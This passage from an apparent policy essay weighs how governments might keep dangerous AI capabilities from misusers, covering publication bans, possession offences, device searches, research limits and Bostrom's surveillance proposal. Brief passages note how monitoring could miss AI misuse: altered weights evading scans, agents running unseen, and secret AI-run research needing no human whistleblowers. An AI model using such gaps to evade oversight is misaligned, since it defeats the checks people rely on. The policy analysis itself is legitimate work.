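Governments can gain more time by starting earlier. In 2025 Toner argued that it was already time to prepare for novices making known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving them meaningful help. A government that acted on that warning would have had well over a year to prepare by December 2026, far longer than the measured lag in hacking. That would be enough time to stockpile masks and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. It may not be enough to develop one of the other measures Toner lists, a vaccine against all strains of flu, which researchers have been working on for decades. A publication ban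 that adds six months would make little difference to a project of that length.

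## Extending the regime to lasting denial

Some defences, such as a vaccine against all strains of flu, may take decades to develop, and a government might want to keep dangerous help with biology from misusers until then. It could start with bans on publication, rules for hosting sites and checks on API customers. But the capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce and run, so more people can do so every year, and the government would have to extend its controls to them too.

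Suppose a closed model is the first that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Only a few developers could build another one, and the government can require them to guard their weights and get permission before publishing. A year later, smaller developers catch up, and one of them publishes. The government now needs hosting sites to delete copies and cloud companies to refuse to run them. Determined users move to their own servers, so officials have to find and inspect those. Once a model with the same ability fits on a gaming graphics card, officials have to search ordinary people's computers.

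Researchers keep this process going by finding cheaper ways to train and run models, so the government eventually has to restrict their work too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people could push frontier AI forward. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and chip-company employee.

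The counts in this table measure different things, so only their rough size matters.

| Who the regime must cover | How many | New power needed | How evasion would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers near the frontier | 14 to 16 new models a year, in Kumar and Manning's median forecast | Permission before publishing; security rules for weights | An unapproved model appears online |
| Hosting sites and cloud companies | About 2,500 new models a day on Hugging Face, from 华尔街见闻's figures | Orders to scan and delete files; checks on customers | Copies on foreign sites or BitTorrent; a renamed model for sale |
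| Owners of small servers | About 17,000 sites, if 5 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's estimates are in groups of 64 | Registration, inspection and searches of premises | Gaps in chip sales records; electricity use rarely stands out |
| Owners of ordinary computers | Millions | Possession offences; searches of private devices | Usually only through an informant, a search or an attack |
| Researchers whose methods lower the cost | Tens of thousands, in Scher's estimate | Review before publication; interviews; monitoring at work | Unfamiliar methods in training code; models that improve without explanation |

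Although researchers come last in the table, a government would have to restrict their work early. Once a published method has reduced the computing power needed for a capability to what home computers can provide, no later rule can raise it again.

### Offences for downloading or keeping weights

A publication ban applies to developers, and a removal order applies to hosts. To punish someone who merely has a copy, a government needs an offence of downloading or possessing it.

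Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 that many people read as making it a crime to download Chinese AI models. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that someone who knowingly did so could face up to 20 years in jail, a million-dollar fine, or both.

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit the "importation" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. The bill does not mention downloading or possession, and it leaves importation undefined, though it takes its definition of exports from existing law. Since its definition of technology includes software, a court could well treat a download from a server in China as an import. That reading is harder to apply to a copy of DeepSeek's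 model on an American server, because the file is already in the country.

The criminal penalties, borrowed from export law, would apply only to wilful violations, while civil penalties would not require wilfulness. Someone who downloaded a model before the ban took effect could apparently keep it and pass copies to other Americans.

Even on the broadest reading, the bill would be a poor defence against misuse, because it would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous French one. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the bill's purpose as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". PolicySoup's tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

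Britain has passed a much narrower law that does cover possession. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The term covers programs and electronic information, so it can include model weights. The maximum sentence is five years. The section did not take effect when the Act became law in April. People have a defence if they can prove that they were sent the model unasked and did not keep it for long, or that they had no reason to suspect what it was. According to the UK government's factsheet on the Act (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse.

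Lawmakers could write that offence because nobody outside law enforcement and a few testing bodies has a good reason to keep such a model. They would struggle to write one for models that help with hacking, because the weights that help a gang break into a hospital also help the hospital's security team find the weakness first. Lawmakers could limit the offence to copies altered to stop refusing requests, but security teams and safety researchers use those too.

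Another option is to require proof that the person meant to help a crime. The US Congress chose this for bomb-making instructions, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft would have criminalised putting any such instructions on the internet. The law that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar rule for weights would spare honest users, but it would not remove the millions of existing copies.

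### Searches of private devices

Police can enforce a possession offence only if they can find the file. The British Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect it holds child sexual abuse material, and refusing is an offence. According to the UK government, a scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the device's contents with a police database of millions of known files. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent of the examinations produced useful intelligence.

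The scan misses any illegal image that is not yet in the database. It would work less well for model weights because altered copies would no longer match. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprinting tool is slower and cannot identify weights inside an encrypted archive. Travellers could also leave the model at home and download it again when they arrive.

House searches would be too slow as a general method. Britain has roughly 28 million households, so police searching 1,000 homes a day would need about 77 years to search them all. A government could instead order the makers of operating systems to scan every computer for banned weights. That would be fast, but it would put a state search program on the computers of millions of people who are not suspected of anything, and a competent misuser would avoid the scan by installing an operating system that doesn't include it.

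### Limits on research

Possession offences and searches do not stop the compute needed to reach a given capability from falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

Barnett and Scher, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry mainly about superintelligence rather than criminals. They start from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Lasting denial of a single dangerous skill would need some of the same controls, because cheaper training undermines both policies.

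Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers obey such limits. An AI system could read all the code at a high-risk company and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors learn no trade secrets. Inspectors could also work full-time inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator's inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. American law already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of some patent applications.

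These checks work best on organisations that inspectors already know about. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed around half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some ideas that look good on eight chips fail at large scale, so secret researchers would often need a big cluster to test theirs. Scher therefore recommends reviewing the training code run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods.

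A criminal ban would also discourage people who expected to get away with breaking it. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. At the sixfold yearly rate, the cost of reaching a given capability now halves in under five months. If effort fell to 10 per cent and efficiency gains slowed in proportion, halving would take almost four years, and a $100 million training run would need about 30 years to fall to half a million dollars. No other measure in the table could slow the spread of capabilities to small servers and home computers as much.

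But a ban on papers would slow useful AI just as much. Methods that make training cheaper rarely apply to only one skill, so one that helps someone build a virology model also helps a hospital build a translation model. The ban would also be harder to defend in American courts than a ban on weights. AI systems are taking over more of the research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor these systems with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people, but once AI does the research, a secret project would need only chips and a capable model, with no human researchers who might reveal it.

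### Binding international inspection

Researchers can move to another country, so limits on their work would last only if other governments enforced them too. Scher borrows much of his inspection system from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one country can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, so the convention gives little evidence of what would happen if one did.

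To detect secret projects, Scher relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a secret military laboratory would risk far more than a banker who loses a job for reporting fraud, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family as well.

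Secret data centres are the most difficult problem Barnett identifies. Researchers could use them to test new methods or run AI systems that do the research, and inspectors cannot monitor chips they don't know exist. States may also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

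Barnett is more pessimistic about models that already exist, and calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". A company might promise to delete a dangerous model, but training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. The company could also have hidden a copy before the inspectors came. Under lasting denial, governments would have to worry about a hidden copy for decades.

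Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could use inspection powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. He is also unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research. According to the draft treaty, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, nonproliferation specialists Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that methods based on nuclear inspections are no longer enough, because once a model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or verify what the model is for. They propose a global tax on AI products that rises with a product's potential to help build weapons of mass destruction. Such a tax might persuade a company to keep a dangerous model behind an API, which would help a policy of delay, but it could not make anyone give up a copy they already had.

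### Kapoor and Narayanan's challenge

Kapoor and Narayanan predict this kind of escalation. They note that open-weight models and widely available APIs put new capabilities in public hands within months. A government determined to prevent misuse must therefore restrict both, and it needs a licensing system to decide which models companies may release. Its demands keep growing as capabilities advance. Kapoor and Narayanan ask where supporters would stop, and whether supporters would accept limits on open weights, government approval of every new model, or restrictions on researchers moving between countries. If supporters cannot say, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect ever greater demands.

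The argument is sound if the goal is lasting denial. A fixed capability spreads to more people, and a government that insists on containing it has to extend its restrictions to them. A policy of delay creates much less pressure to expand restrictions, because the government can drop each one once the capability has become common.

The prediction that governments will take the extra powers is weaker. In Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples, Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill and the US government largely gave up its controls on encryption. The government also lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models after 18 days. But in another of their examples government powers did grow, as dynamite bombings helped bring about the FBI's surveillance system. A regime of lasting denial might therefore grow as they fear, or it might stall halfway, with the public already bearing much of the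 burden and misusers still able to get the model.

A supporter's silence about limits does not prove that limits would fail. But it is fair to demand that supporters say how they would limit the restrictions, because lawmakers can write limits into a statute. For example, they could make each restriction expire, and rule out possession offences and controls on research papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an "extraordinary" measure suggest where the regime should stop. A measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Licensing a few developers already acts on expected harm and burdens companies for what others might do. Extending the regime from cloud companies to people who own small servers would impose a different kind of burden. Cloud companies sell a service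 and already keep customer records, whereas the server owners are only using their own property. A government that wants a delay of some months can stop before regulating these owners.

### Three replies

Supporters can answer that a regime can be useful without reaching everyone, because removing a model from the main hosts might deter many opportunists without any house searches. That is a good reason to adopt the milder controls, but relying on them means giving up on lasting denial, because some people will still obtain the model.

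They can also argue that a government may be able to control one narrow ability even if general ability spreads. Developers can leave text about biological threats out of the training data, and most users would never notice. Scher describes a similar approach to AI systems that could automate AI research. An agreement might limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the trained model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Leaving out text about biological threats would burden society much less, because far more people need help with code than with dangerous viruses.

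Narrow control has the same weaknesses as testing and data filtering. A low test score does not prove that the ability is absent, and a user can supply knowledge that the developer left out of the training data. Narrow control could delay access to dangerous biological capabilities by years, but testing would still have to continue.

The third reply, from Barnett, is that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would cost far less than containing it afterwards. His plan would ban training above a compute threshold and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, but people could keep using existing models.

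Banning the training of dangerous models has clear advantages over searching homes, but it comes too late to prevent hacking at the level of GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. It might still be in time for a model that could design a new pandemic virus. But Barnett admits that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the ban would have to cover many models that would have turned out harmless. As training became more efficient, governments would also have to lower the threshold or restrict the research behind those gains. A ban spares ordinary computer owners but places a heavier burden on developers and researchers, and everyone would lose the medicines and other benefits that stronger models might have brought.

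### The material a bomb needs

Advocates of strict control often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess more than 80 years after Hiroshima. Governments have had a great advantage in limiting their spread because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Someone with a complete design still needs this material, and needs more of it for each additional bomb.

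AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input equivalent to uranium that a group of governments could keep to themselves. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them in large numbers, and other countries may learn to make their own. Unlike uranium, chips are also not used up, so a person who has 64 of them can run one banned model after another. Copying a model consumes nothing. The article concludes that export controls can give a country time but cannot permanently keep a general-purpose technology from others.

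An attacker who wants to make a virus still needs physical things, such as DNA, laboratory equipment and somewhere to work. These are much easier to get than plutonium, and many laboratories have legitimate reasons to buy them. But a government can monitor suppliers of synthetic DNA more easily than every computer that might hold instructions.

### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion without rare material, using some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The government might first ban physics research, but scientists would guess the secret, leak it or discover it abroad. After several cities had burned, the government would confiscate glass and batteries, punish possession and raid homes. These measures resemble the later rows of the table, though in Bostrom's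 scenario limits on research come first.

Bostrom applies this to technology in general. Some future invention might let one person or a small group cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use it and that no punishment would deter them. The state would then have to catch each of them while they were still preparing, which would require watching everybody all the time. Bostrom describes a device with cameras and microphones that each citizen wears around the neck. AI software interprets the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

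A country that refused to adopt the system would be a safe haven for attackers, so a global authority would have to be able to impose it. Bostrom also thinks governments might have to build the system in advance, because such a weapon could be used within hours or days of its discovery. He leaves open whether the world is like this and whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers.

His argument also helps to show when partial barriers fail. Suppose nobody knows how many determined attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on). Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, so if the uncertainty spans three to six such ranges, halving removes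 only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Barriers do much better when few people try and most attempts fail. Nobody knows which case applies to AI-assisted biological attacks.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That lowers the risk, but in Bostrom's most extreme cases a single person would be enough.

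The objection that such a system could be abused is harder to answer. Bostrom concedes that it could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority punish unpopular beliefs. He calls building the system and promising to leave it switched off "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, though he leaves open whether this would work in practice.

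Mistakes would also harm many people. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The actual ratio may be higher, since a detector as accurate as the one imagined earlier for screening AI users would flag about a thousand innocent people for each real plotter, or around eight million worldwide.

The system might not catch misuse of AI reliably. Bostrom points out that officers would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would record whatever people typed and read. But an AI agent can run overnight on a computer with its screen off, and a camera around the owner's neck would record very little of what the agent did.

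Toner complains that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer, and she asks those who want something milder not to imply it. Bostrom himself thinks it might be prudent to start with smaller steps. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, track key materials and equipment, and have a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. These rules would affect some laboratories and their suppliers, and would also work against an attacker who had never used an AI model.
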